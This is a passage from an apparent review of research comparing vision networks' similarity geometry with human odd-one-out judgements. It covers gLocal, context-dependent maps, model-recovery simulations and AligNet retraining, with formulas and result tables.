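The evidence is mostly about broad structure, though. The set of 144 images contains three pictures of each of 48 kinds of object, so only 144 of its 10,296 pairs, or 1.4%, show two objects of the same kind. A network could get every one of those distances wrong and barely lower its correlation. A network that predicts choices better also doesn't always match the distances better. The last network in the table had the highest odd-one-out accuracy of the three after fitting, by about a third of a point, but the lowest correlation on the 144 images.

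### What happens to close neighbours

The linear map disrupted much of the fine structure. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest other image in CLIP's representation space and checked whether it was still the nearest after applying the map. It was for only 12.2% of the images.

The choices and the penalty both contribute to this. People judged only one photograph of each object, so no triplet compares two dogs. The objects in each triplet were random, so the answer seldom depends on anything finer than a broad category. A direction that separates a sitting dog from a running one therefore doesn't improve the predictions, and the penalty shrinks it by pulling every entry of W towards zero. The neighbours that remain tend to share a category, but not necessarily pose, colour or the number of objects in the picture.

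Individual distances show both a benefit and a drawback of the map. In CLIP's original space, a cat was closer to a traffic light (0.285) than an otter was to a warthog (0.305), which few people would agree with. The map corrected the order by moving the cat and the traffic light 1.379 apart. But it also left the otter and the warthog only 0.006 apart, at almost the same point.

The remedy is the gLocal transform, short for global-local, which changes the penalty and adds a new term. Instead of pulling W towards zero, the penalty pulls it towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, which leaves every direction in proportion. A direction that the choices say nothing about then keeps its original length relative to the others. The full objective is

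$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{choices}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\lVert W-cI\rVert^2$$

where c is the average of the diagonal entries of W, and α sets the balance between the human choices and the old neighbourhoods.

The local term uses ImageNet images and no human data at all. For each image i, the method turns its original cosine similarities to all the other images into probabilities with a softmax, so that close neighbours get most of the weight. It does the same with the similarities after the map, and penalises the difference:

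$$L_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j} q_{ij}\,\log r_{ij}$$

Here m is the number of images, q_ij is the original probability and r_ij is the new one. If j was a close neighbour of i and the map moves it away, r_ij falls and the loss rises. If the two images started far apart, q_ij is close to zero, so the map can move them almost freely as long as they don't become close neighbours.

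With the new penalty alone, 73.7% of images kept their nearest neighbour. Adding the local term raised this to 76.3%, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the effect on this measure. The broad structure still changed. In the ten directions with the most variation, the gLocal space resembled the unconstrained map's space, and in the other 758 it resembled the original network's. The cat and the traffic light ended up at 0.982, and the otter and the warthog at 0.382.

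The unconstrained map and gLocal match human choices and distances almost equally well, even though most images have different nearest neighbours in the two spaces. This is the most telling result for the question of human-like geometry. For CLIP ViT-L/14, odd-one-out accuracy was 60.13% with the unconstrained map and 60.05% with gLocal, and the correlations with the three other datasets differed by at most 0.001. gLocal's better fine structure comes from CLIP rather than from people, and none of these datasets can show whether people's fine distances look like CLIP's.

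### Does the new geometry help with other tasks?

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the spaces on two tasks that depend heavily on distances. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learns from five labelled examples of each class and then labels new images. In anomaly detection, the method is given images of one class, such as airplanes, and flags any new image that lies far from the five nearest of them. The anomaly score below is the chance, in percent, that a random anomaly ranks as more unusual than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50. Each number is an average over several datasets.

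| Network | Task | Own distances | Unconstrained map | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | Few-shot | 53.1 | 41.2 | 55.0 |
| CLIP RN50 | Anomaly | 89.7 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Few-shot | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Anomaly | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion images | Few-shot | 71.1 | 50.7 | 72.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion images | Anomaly | 94.8 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

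The unconstrained map lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's score by twenty points in few-shot learning, where fine distinctions often decide the answer. It hurt anomaly detection less and sometimes improved it. gLocal improved the averages on both tasks for all three networks, and it helped most where broad categories matter. It raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 73.7 to 87.1 in a test where the known images and the test images came from different members of a broad category. On the datasets with the finest categories, the networks trained on the largest collections of captions gained nothing or lost about a point.

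gLocal didn't consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet. ResNet-50 gained ten points on one few-shot dataset with broad classes and lost three on CIFAR-100, which has finer classes. Anomaly detection mostly got worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks don't encode the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no linear map could recover them.

A control experiment supports the idea that what people chose matters. It replaced each human answer with one of the two objects the person had not picked, then fitted gLocal again. This either left the space unchanged or made performance substantially worse, so the gains don't come from extra training on just any triplets. They show that human choices contain a useful broad arrangement of objects, but not that the resulting distances match people's.

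### One fixed set of distances?

All of these methods assume that people have one set of distances to match, which psychologists have disputed for decades. In 1977 Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is distance in a space, because human judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. The distance from a to b always equals the distance from b to a, but people may find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea. Attarian and colleagues, who give this example, also found asymmetry in their bird data. Their model predicted people's judgements better when the similarity of a query picture to a reference picture could differ from the similarity in the other direction. Asymmetry is less of a problem for the odd-one-out task, where no picture serves as the reference.

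However, context can change which item is the odd one out even when the three items stay the same. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example "apple, orange, android", where android is the odd one out if the topic is fruit and orange is if the topic is operating systems. No fixed set of distances can give both answers. Distances can still predict judgements very well if each dimension gets a weight that changes with the context, as Robert Nosofsky proposed in 1986.

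Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this idea into a linear map. Their model takes three pictures and a fourth that serves as context. After a fixed linear map and a rescaling to length one, the similarity of pictures i and j in context c is

$$s_{ij|c}=\tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\,\tilde{x}_j$$

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture, and A_c determines which directions count. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. Without context, the model groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. With a deer as context, it groups the animals and picks the canoe, as the human participant did.

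| Network | Own distances | Fixed map | Context-dependent map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, human-aligned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added seven to ten points over the fixed map. It added about nine even for the versions produced by AligNet, a method that retrains the whole network to match human judgements.

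The gain is weaker evidence against fixed distances than it looks, because of how Born and colleagues built the triplets. Participants saw a query picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then combined the two chosen pictures with one that the participant had passed over, labelled that one the odd one out, and used the query as the context. The right answer is therefore always the picture least like the query, so a model with fixed distances could answer by choosing the picture farthest from the query. But their fixed map doesn't receive the query, and they report no fixed model that does. Some of the seven to ten points must come from the extra information in the query, and the experiment can't show how many come from distances that change.

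Another objection is that the distances, even if fixed, may not belong in ordinary flat space. In hyperbolic space, which is curved, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, in which each step down from "animal" to "mammal" to "zebra" multiplies the number of branches. Márton, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human-Machine Representational Alignment in Hyperbolic Space*, fitted a hyperbolic version of SPoSE to the THINGS choices. It predicted 65.8% of a test set of 15,640 triplets, compared with 64.7% for ordinary SPoSE with the same 49 dimensions. On the validation set of about 450,000 triplets, the scores were nearly equal, at 64.04% and 63.98%. The hyperbolic version also had a much weaker sparsity penalty, so the gain on the test set may not be due to the curvature. Two hyperbolic relatives of CLIP, also trained on captions,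 scored within 0.6 points of CLIP on both sets, and one scored slightly below it on the validation set. Although curved and flat spaces arrange distant objects quite differently, the human choices provide little evidence for one over the other.

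## Testing whether the best-fitting network is the right one

Human choices fail to separate some rival networks, just as they fail to separate curved and flat spaces. When Avitan and Golan fitted linear maps to the THINGS choices for 20 vision networks, a CLIP ResNet-50, trained on captioned images, reached 59.6% and a ViT-L/16, trained to name objects, reached 59.3%. (This is evidently a different ViT-L/16 from the one in the earlier table, since its own distances score 53.7% rather than 37.0%.) No single network was significantly better than all the others. Perhaps networks with very different training really are about equally human-like, or perhaps the fitting hides how they differ.

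Researchers can use a simulation called model recovery to test whether the best-fitting network is the right one. They generate data from a model they know and check whether their analysis picks that model as the best. Human data can't settle the question because nobody knows the true human geometry.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran an early test of this kind, with the activity of a known network in place of brain recordings. They used linear regression to predict that activity from each of six candidate architectures, including the correct one. The correct architecture usually predicted it best, but not for every layer. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has none. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the unknown system had feedback. The simulated recordings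 contained no noise, but human choices contain a lot, so Avitan and Golan included realistic noise in their version of the test.

### How the simulation works

1. Avitan and Golan fit a linear map for each of the 20 networks to about 4.5 million human choices.
2. They adjust each fitted network's temperature until its answers vary as much as people's do.
3. They pick one fitted network as the generator, draw random triplets that are not in THINGS, and sample one answer to each from the generator's probabilities.
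4. They fit new maps for all 20 networks, including the generator, using only the synthetic answers.
5. They score every network on triplets of images that the fitting did not use. Recovery succeeds if the generator has the highest accuracy.

In the second step, Avitan and Golan choose T so that the fitted network's highest predicted probability for a triplet averages 67.8%, the noise ceiling, across the 1,000 triplets with answers from about 30 people each. A triplet with probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 contributes 48% to that average. Ordinary calibration would make networks that predict people badly give noisier answers. This method makes all the generators equally noisy, so noise alone can't make one harder to recover than another.

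For the last two steps, Avitan and Golan split the 1,854 images into thirds. Each third served once as the test set. They used about 989 of the remaining images for training and 247 for choosing the strength of the penalty, then averaged the three test accuracies. They ran 30 random draws for each of the 20 generators, or 600 simulations per data size, and tried 18 sizes, from 50 training triplets to 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the generator 5% of the time.

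They also replaced the original linear-probing penalty of Muttenthaler and colleagues with the one from the gLocal transform. If the original penalty is too strong, the predictions approach one third for each item, whereas too strong a gLocal penalty just brings back the network's own distances. The new penalty works out as

$$\min_{\gamma}\lVert W-\gamma I\rVert^2=\lVert W\rVert^2-\frac{(\operatorname{tr}W)^2}{p}$$

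where p is the number of features and tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries. Take a network with two features. A map that doubles both costs 8 under the old penalty and nothing under the new one, because it leaves their proportions alone. A map that triples one feature and leaves the other unchanged costs 10 under the old penalty and 10 − 16/2 = 2 under the new one. When each penalty had its best strength, the two gave similar accuracy on the human choices, although the formal test of equivalence allowed differences of up to five points.

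### How often the right network wins

With a few thousand triplets, the network that generated the data fit best in fewer than 20% of the simulations. It fit best in fewer than half with 100,000 triplets, and in fewer than 80% even with 4.2 million. Avitan and Golan then added ten networks, most of them trained on images and text, and also checked whether the best-fitting network at least had the same kind of training or architecture as the one that generated the data.

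| What the analysis had to identify | Number of options | Correct with 4.2 million triplets |
|---|---|---|
| The network, original set | 20 | Below 80% |
| The network, larger set | 30 | About 70% |
| The type of training objective (labels, images alone, or images with text) | 3 | 73.7% |
| The type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 2 | 70.3% |

The last two results are worse than they look, because finding the exact network also means getting its type of training and architecture right. These scores therefore can't fall below the roughly 70% for exact recovery, and they are barely above it. When the analysis picked the wrong network, it usually got the type of training and the type of architecture wrong too.

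Recovery didn't improve when every network's map had the same number of adjustable values. A layer with 4,096 features normally gets a far larger map than one with 512, which could have hurt recovery. To test this, Avitan and Golan reran the simulations with only the 500 strongest components of each network's features, so every network had a 500-by-500 map.

Chance in the scoring can't explain much either. At the largest size, each test set has about 525,000 triplets, enough to measure accuracy to within roughly 0.1 points. The errors were also systematic, with OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 wrongly chosen most often. Removing it would not have solved the problem, because four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, on data they had generated.

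CLIP ResNet-50 also had the highest accuracy on the real human choices. This is probably related to its high accuracy on the generated answers. All the generators approximate the same human choices, so a network that predicts people well should also predict the approximations well. Its first place on the human data is weak evidence that its original representation is the most human-like, since it often comes first even when another network generates the answers.

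### What fitting does to the distances

To find out why the wrong networks fit best, Avitan and Golan compared dissimilarity matrices for the 1,854 images before and after fitting to the human choices. Before fitting, the matrices of two different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. These are Pearson correlations, corrected for the fact that distances sharing an image are not independent. Fitting made the matrices much more alike and moved every network towards VICE, the human embedding that Avitan and Golan used as a stand-in for human geometry.

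Some networks had much further to go than others. The shift in the next table is one minus the correlation between a network's distances before and after fitting. Effective dimensionality measures how evenly the variation is spread over directions:

$$\text{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where λ_i is the variance along direction i. Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2.

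| Network | Shift | ED before | ED after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 47 | 16 | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.21 | 88 | 50 | 53.7% | 59.3% |
| NASNet Large | 0.52 | 259 | 118 | 38.0% | 51.1% |
| EfficientNet B7 | 0.55 | 138 | 218 | 40.9% | 52.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.62 | 68 | 53 | 36.9% | 50.7% |

The last three networks often fit their own data worse than another network did. They started far from VICE and moved a long way, whereas CLIP ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16 started closer. Effective dimensionality fell in all 20 networks except EfficientNet B7.

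Avitan and Golan then used regression to predict the generator's lead over a rival, which is its accuracy minus the rival's. The lead was smaller when the generator had shifted a lot (a standardised coefficient of −0.23) and when its fitted features had high effective dimensionality (−0.46). It was larger when the rival had shifted a lot (0.50). The number of parameters made no significant difference. The estimates are rough because there were only 20 networks, and the 95% interval for the coefficient on the rival's shift runs from 0.29 to 0.84.

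The result for shifts is also more robust than the one for dimensionality. Avitan and Golan repeated the regression with intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions needed to describe the points, estimated from the distances between near neighbours. Both shifts remained significant predictors, but dimensionality did not.

The penalty may be why large shifts matter. If Inception-ResNet-V2 generates the synthetic answers, they come from a geometry far from its original one. When fitting starts again from the original, it has to recover that whole change from noisy answers while the penalty pulls it back toward the start. CLIP ResNet-50 starts much closer to a human-like geometry, so a small change may be enough for it to fit the answers better than Inception-ResNet-V2 does.

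Given unlimited answers about enough images, the network that generated the answers should in principle fit them best, because the fitting can choose a map that reproduces its similarities exactly. But all 4.2 million answers concern the same 989 or so images, and 17 of the 20 networks have more features than that, so some directions in their feature space remain unconstrained. This can't be the whole explanation, because recovery was no better with 500 components, which 989 images can span. Avitan and Golan varied only the number of triplets, so it is unknown whether more images would raise the plateau.

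### Accuracy against identifiability

If flexible fitting hides the differences between networks, the simplest remedy is a less flexible fit. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with the networks' own distances, with a diagonal map that only reweights each feature, and with a map that reduces the features to a few dimensions. They used the same kind of map to generate the data and to analyse it. The more flexible the map, the better the networks predicted people's judgements, but the less often the analysis identified the network that had generated the data.

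The scores on the real human choices partly explain this. The table gives their averages and ranges over the 20 networks, and its second column gives the size of the map for a layer of 2,048 features.

| Map | Values to fit | Mean accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own distances) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% to 53.7% |
| Diagonal | 2,048 | 49.4% | 39.9% to 55.8% |
| 30 output dimensions | 61,440 | 55.7% | 51.2% to 59.4% |
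| Full | 4,194,304 | 55.5% | 50.7% to 59.6% |

The full map raises the average by 12 points but nearly halves the range, from 17 points to 9. It also reorders the networks. A SimCLR network, trained on images without labels, rises from 17th place to 5th, while ConvNeXt falls from 6th to 16th. The choice of map therefore changes which kind of training appears to produce human-like vision.

The full map is also no more accurate on average than the one with 30 output dimensions, despite having 68 times as many values to fit, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has little reason to use it.

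### Human-like after fitting, or before?

Fitting may still make the geometry more human-like. The move towards VICE is only weak evidence that it does, because VICE was fitted to the same choices. Better evidence is Muttenthaler and colleagues' earlier finding that maps fitted to THINGS also improve the match with human arrangements of other images.

But the accuracy after fitting measures the network and its map together, so it is much weaker evidence of how human-like the network was to begin with. Inception-ResNet-V2 gains 14 points from fitting, and its distances afterwards correlate at only 0.38 with its original ones. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to argue that people see as they do because their visual system learned something like captions or object names, but not to someone building an image search engine, who will use the fitted distances anyway.

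Other comparisons of networks point the same way. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well different similarity measures separate families of networks, and RSA did best overall. Among measures that map one network onto another, separation got worse as the map became more flexible, from matching individual units, to rotating the whole space, to any linear map. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found the same order, but suggests that linear maps may separate families less well because the information they can extract really is more consistent across families than the geometry is.

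If so, fitted networks converge because they already contained much the same information before fitting. Avitan and Golan's simulations don't rule this out, but even then the fitted score wouldn't measure the original distances. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can be highly similar linearly without being similar under RSA, even on hard tasks, where theory predicts strong agreement between the networks' individual units.

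### How far the result reaches

The recovery rates apply only to these 20 or 30 networks and to behaviour on the THINGS task. A set of more similar candidates would presumably have lower recovery rates. A brain recording gives many continuous measurements per image instead of one choice among three, so Avitan and Golan say we can't infer from their results how severe the problem is for brain data.

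A more basic limit of the simulations is that the true model is always among the candidates. In a real comparison, the true model is the human visual system, and no candidate network is equivalent to it. Passing a recovery test is therefore necessary for a trustworthy comparison but not sufficient. However, the simulations also count any lead as a win, however small. A careful researcher would call a near-tie a tie, as Avitan and Golan did with the human data, and so avoid some of the errors.

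### Three ways out

Avitan and Golan's first suggestion is to change the stimuli. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) pointed out in *Controversial Stimuli* that networks that perform well tend to agree on ordinary images, so most trials with random images do little to distinguish them. They proposed synthesising images on which the models disagree, such as a digit that one model labels a 3 and another a 7, and asking people what they see. Avitan and Golan used only random triplets, so nobody yet knows how much controversial triplets would help with the odd-one-out task.

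Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did test this with faces, in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, and asked 864 people to order pairs of faces by how different the two looked. With randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they fit these judgements. With faces optimised to make the networks disagree, four of the six beat the other two. Simulated recovery was also higher with these faces, but Guo and colleagues had selected the 12 best of 36 candidate sets partly by recovery rate, which favours that result.

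Guo and colleagues didn't fit a map to the human judgements, because fitting might obscure the effect of the original training. Across all their conditions, three networks still tied for first: one trained to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a face, one trained to identify people in photographs, and one trained to name ordinary objects. All fell well short of the noise ceiling, and the optimised front-facing faces widened the gap. An advantage of controversial images is that they can show that every candidate is wrong, whereas a ranking always puts some network first. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that every candidate being wrong is the usual outcome.

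The second suggestion is to change the metric. Researchers could limit the map to the kinds of difference found between people, or keep its outputs non-negative so that features can't cancel each other out. A Bayesian version would estimate a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. Researchers can also report more than one score. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) does this for brain responses by measuring how well a network recovers each dimension of the response. It compared 29 pairs of networks with the same architecture and nearly equal prediction accuracy, one trained on ImageNet and the other with random weights. In 23 of the pairs, the two networks' profiles across these dimensions differed more than those of most equally accurate pairs of human brains.

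The third approach is to change the models' training task, objective or architecture so that human-like distances emerge without much fitting afterwards. Retraining a whole network on human choices wouldn't count, because it can change every layer rather than a single linear map. A high score afterwards would therefore be even weaker evidence about the original network.

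## Retraining the whole network with AligNet and DreamSim

A linear map can only reweight the features in a network's last layer, so it can't add properties that people care about but the network never learned. Retraining might add them, because it changes how every layer computes its features. The simplest way to retrain a network is to continue its training directly on the THINGS choices, but this kind of fine-tuning usually makes the network worse.

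In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used an indirect method called AligNet. They used the human choices to adjust one strong network, the teacher, and then used the teacher's answers about a million other pictures to retrain several more networks, the students. Most of the detailed results are in the supplement to the 2024 preprint of the same title.

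### Why the THINGS choices are not enough

The 4.7 million choices cover only 1,854 photographs. ViT-B, a common size of vision transformer, has 87 million weights, which is probably enough to move its representation of each photograph to a suitable place without learning anything that carries over to other pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that powerful networks immediately overfit to so few images and lose many of their earlier skills.

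Muttenthaler and colleagues tried direct fine-tuning on two networks with many settings. Almost every setting made the network worse at classifying ImageNet pictures after seeing one labelled example per class. Direct fine-tuning also gave lower odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS than AligNet did, even though it uses the THINGS choices themselves.

The shortage of images may not be the only cause, because AligNet kept most of its benefit for one-shot classification when trained on about 13,000 images, a hundred times fewer than usual. Unlike AligNet, direct fine-tuning also uses random triplets and treats each answer as certain. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave AligNet random triplets, its students did substantially worse.

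### From teacher to students

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images paired with captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues freeze it and fit a map x′ = Wx + b to its 1,152 features. The targets for this fit are probabilities from VICE, the human embedding that represents each coordinate as a bell curve. For every THINGS triplet, they draw 50 sets of coordinates from these curves, compute the choice probabilities for each set and average them. The map then minimises

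$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}p_{tk}\log\frac{p_{tk}}{q_{tk}}+\lambda\lVert W-cI\rVert^2$$

where p_tk is VICE's probability that item k is the odd one out in triplet t, and q_tk is the probability that follows from the mapped features. The penalty is the one from gLocal, which keeps unconstrained directions in proportion. The fit raises the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

Next, Muttenthaler and colleagues run the 1.28 million ImageNet training images through the teacher and group them into 500 clusters of images that the teacher represents similarly. Each new triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. If they had drawn triplets at random, only about 0.3% would have contained two images from the same ImageNet class, so the students would have seen few close comparisons. They generate ten million triplets this way and record the teacher's probabilities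 for each. These probabilities, called soft labels, show which image the teacher chose and how close the choice was.

The students then train on the soft labels, with all their weights free to change:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}u_{tk}\log\frac{u_{tk}}{v_{tk}}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Here u_tk is the teacher's probability, v_tk is the student's, and B is the number of triplets in a batch. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The second term penalises changes in the student's weights θ from their original values θ₀, to limit forgetting.

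Soft labels constrain distances much more than single picks do. Suppose the teacher gives three items probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a student gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Both pick the first item with the same confidence, so a loss based only on that pick would be the same for both. The KL divergence between them is 0.07, and reducing it to zero also puts the two weaker pairs in the teacher's order. Soft labels would therefore have exposed the reversed weak pairs in the four-object example.

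Choice probabilities determine similarities up to a common shift and scale, so a student that matched the teacher's choice probabilities on enough triplets would essentially have the teacher's dot products. The scale is 100 because the student's temperature is 100 and the teacher's is 1. Although AligNet's labels take the form of odd-one-out answers, training on them is close to training on the teacher's distances.

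### Results on choices and distances

The table shows seven students before and after AligNet. The three ViTs learned from ImageNet labels, CapPa from writing captions, the two DINO networks from images alone, and SigLIP from matching images to captions. The arrangement and rating columns give Spearman correlations with human similarities on the same three datasets used to test the gLocal transform.

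| Student | THINGS accuracy | Arrangement, 118 images | Arrangement, 144 images | Ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3% → 59.4% | 0.083 → 0.743 | 0.143 → 0.665 | 0.249 → 0.663 |
| ViT-B | 34.9% → 60.5% | 0.056 → 0.748 | 0.046 → 0.660 | 0.092 → 0.702 |
| ViT-L | 34.8% → 60.8% | 0.041 → 0.751 | 0.095 → 0.664 | 0.118 → 0.704 |
| CapPa | 40.6% → 62.1% | 0.373 → 0.739 | 0.301 → 0.663 | 0.347 → 0.696 |
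| DINOv1 | 46.8% → 60.6% | 0.312 → 0.751 | 0.286 → 0.656 | 0.299 → 0.696 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% → 62.1% | 0.492 → 0.743 | 0.464 → 0.661 | 0.479 → 0.699 |
| SigLIP | 43.2% → 62.5% | 0.277 → 0.751 | 0.332 → 0.659 | 0.386 → 0.707 |

The distances clearly became more human-like on all three datasets.

Full retraining improves on a linear map much more for some networks than for others. For SigLIP, a linear map alone reaches 0.735 on the 118 images, and full retraining adds only 0.016. For ViT-B, the linear map reaches 0.225 and retraining reaches 0.748. This supports the earlier suspicion that networks trained only on ImageNet labels don't linearly encode many of the concepts people use, but retraining can supply them.

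### Three levels of similarity

THINGS can't test comparisons within a category such as dogs, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a set of 473 people's odd-one-out judgements on triplets of ImageNet pictures, with five answers per triplet. The three pictures come from different categories in coarse triplets and from the same category in fine triplets, while in boundary triplets only two share a category.

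The human ceilings are 61.9% for coarse triplets, 65.9% for fine ones and 89.2% for boundary ones. After AligNet, all seven students exceed the coarse and boundary ceilings. This is possible because the ceiling measures how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four, while Levels scores a network against the majority of all five. If four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat, the human score for that triplet is 80%, but a network that picks the starfish scores 100%.

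Response times are another check, because the training didn't use them. People tend to answer slowly when a triplet is hard, so a network with human-like similarities should give nearly equal probabilities to the three items on those triplets. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.184 before AligNet to about 0.5 afterwards. The students had therefore learned something about how close people's decisions were, as well as which item they picked.

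### Which part of the gain comes from people?

AligNet combines human choices, a strong teacher and a method of choosing triplets, so Muttenthaler and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they kept each student frozen and fitted only a linear map to the human choices. In the other, they ran the whole AligNet procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, which had not been fitted to human choices. The table shows the results averaged over the seven students.

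| Human measure | Own distances | Linear map only | Unfitted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS choices | 41.5% | 54.3% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| Arrangement, 118 images | 0.233 | 0.521 | 0.463 | 0.747 |
| Ratings, different categories | 0.281 | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.695 |
| Ratings, same category | 0.348 | 0.362 | 0.438 | 0.474 |
| Levels, coarse | 44.5% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 50.4% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
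| Levels, boundary | 86.7% | 90.0% | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from copying a teacher that was not trained on any THINGS choices, which raises the average correlation on the 118 images from 0.233 to 0.463. Fitting the teacher to people's choices first adds another 0.284.

The human choices help much less with fine distinctions than with coarse ones. They add 0.266 to the correlation with ratings across different categories but only 0.036 within a category, such as when comparing two animals. On Levels, they add nearly 13 points on coarse triplets and about three on fine ones. DINOv1, which did best on fine triplets before AligNet, scored 62.9% on them both before and after.

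### Equal accuracy with unequal distances

Before any retraining, models that were more accurate on THINGS mostly also had distances that correlated more strongly with those in the 118-image arrangement. DINOv2 was highest on both measures, at 51.2% and 0.492, and ViT-L was lowest on both, at 34.8% and 0.041.

However, ViT-L agreed with people on 93.7% of the boundary triplets in Levels, more than any other untuned student. Boundary triplets only require a model to place two pictures of the same class close together, which ViT-L had learned to do without learning a human-like arrangement of the classes themselves. Tests on boundary triplets alone would have made it look extremely human-like, although its distances on the 118 images were almost unrelated to people's.

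The two ViT-S controls are almost equally accurate on the standard THINGS task, at 50.01% with the linear map and 49.97% with the unfitted teacher. But the version with the unfitted teacher, which never used human choices, has more human-like distances. Its correlation is 0.520 with the 118-image arrangement and 0.486 with the 144-image arrangement, compared with 0.367 and 0.353 for the version with the linear map. Fitting to THINGS choices can apparently raise accuracy on that task more than it improves the underlying geometry, at least when the network lacks the right features.

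The fitted teacher shows the same kind of mismatch. Its THINGS accuracy (61.7%) is higher than that of four of its seven students, yet all seven match both arrangement datasets better than it does. The margins are small (on the 118 images, 0.723 for the teacher and 0.739 to 0.751 for the students).

### How the categories moved

In the original ViT-B, lizards lie close to some plants and fruits that resemble them in texture, colour or background. After AligNet training, lizards lie close to other animals. To test whether this change was general, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared distances before and after training at four levels of WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that organises the ImageNet labels.

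The next table gives the changes for ViT-B in standard deviations. A negative number means the pictures moved closer together relative to other pairs.

| Relation | Example | AligNet | Unfitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category | Two golden retrievers | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same basic category | Poodle and golden retriever | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same broad category | Owl and poodle | −0.75 | −0.83 |
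| Different broad categories | Owl and truck | +0.40 | −0.10 |

With AligNet, the closer two pictures are in the hierarchy, the more they converge. With the unfitted teacher, two pictures of golden retrievers move apart. The pairs on which the two versions differ most suggest that the unfitted teacher separates pictures by superficial properties, such as whether they are in colour or black and white.

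Lampinen and Greff write that the students follow human conceptual hierarchies without explicit supervision. AligNet uses no category names, but two of the three pictures in every triplet come from the same cluster in the fitted teacher's space, and training on the soft labels usually rewards the student for representing those two as similar. If the clusters follow human categories, the students will too. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that both the sampling and the labels build in this structure.

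The earlier layers of ViT-B also change in broadly the same direction, although the loss doesn't constrain them directly, and the changes grow towards the output. AligNet changed scores by less than two points on a separate test of human judgements about small distorted image patches, which used only the first five layers of each network. Most of the reorganisation therefore happens late in the network.

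### The teacher's geometry or people's?

The students' broad geometry comes almost entirely from AligNet. Before training on it, their correlations with the 118-image arrangement ranged from 0.041 to 0.492. Afterwards, the correlations were all within 0.012 of one another, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found no significant differences in how well the students matched people. They also trained a ViT-B from random weights on AligNet alone, and it matched the THINGS choices almost as well as the pretrained students did. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the original network from its score after AligNet, as Avitan and Golan's simulations would suggest.

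The students copy labels that are several steps removed from people's answers. VICE turns individual answers into probabilities, a linear map of SigLIP's features approximates those probabilities, and the mapped network labels pictures that no participant judged. For example, the soft label for a pair of ImageNet dogs comes from SigLIP's features, reweighted by a map that learned only from comparisons between different objects.

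To find out whether people agree with such labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues picked 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single ImageNet category. They chose the pairs on which two versions of ViT-B disagreed most, one trained with the fitted teacher and the other with the unfitted teacher. Forty-nine new participants rated how similar the two pictures in each pair were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.641 with the similarities from the version trained with the fitted teacher and at −0.122 with those from the other version. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the version trained with the fitted teacher placed closer together.

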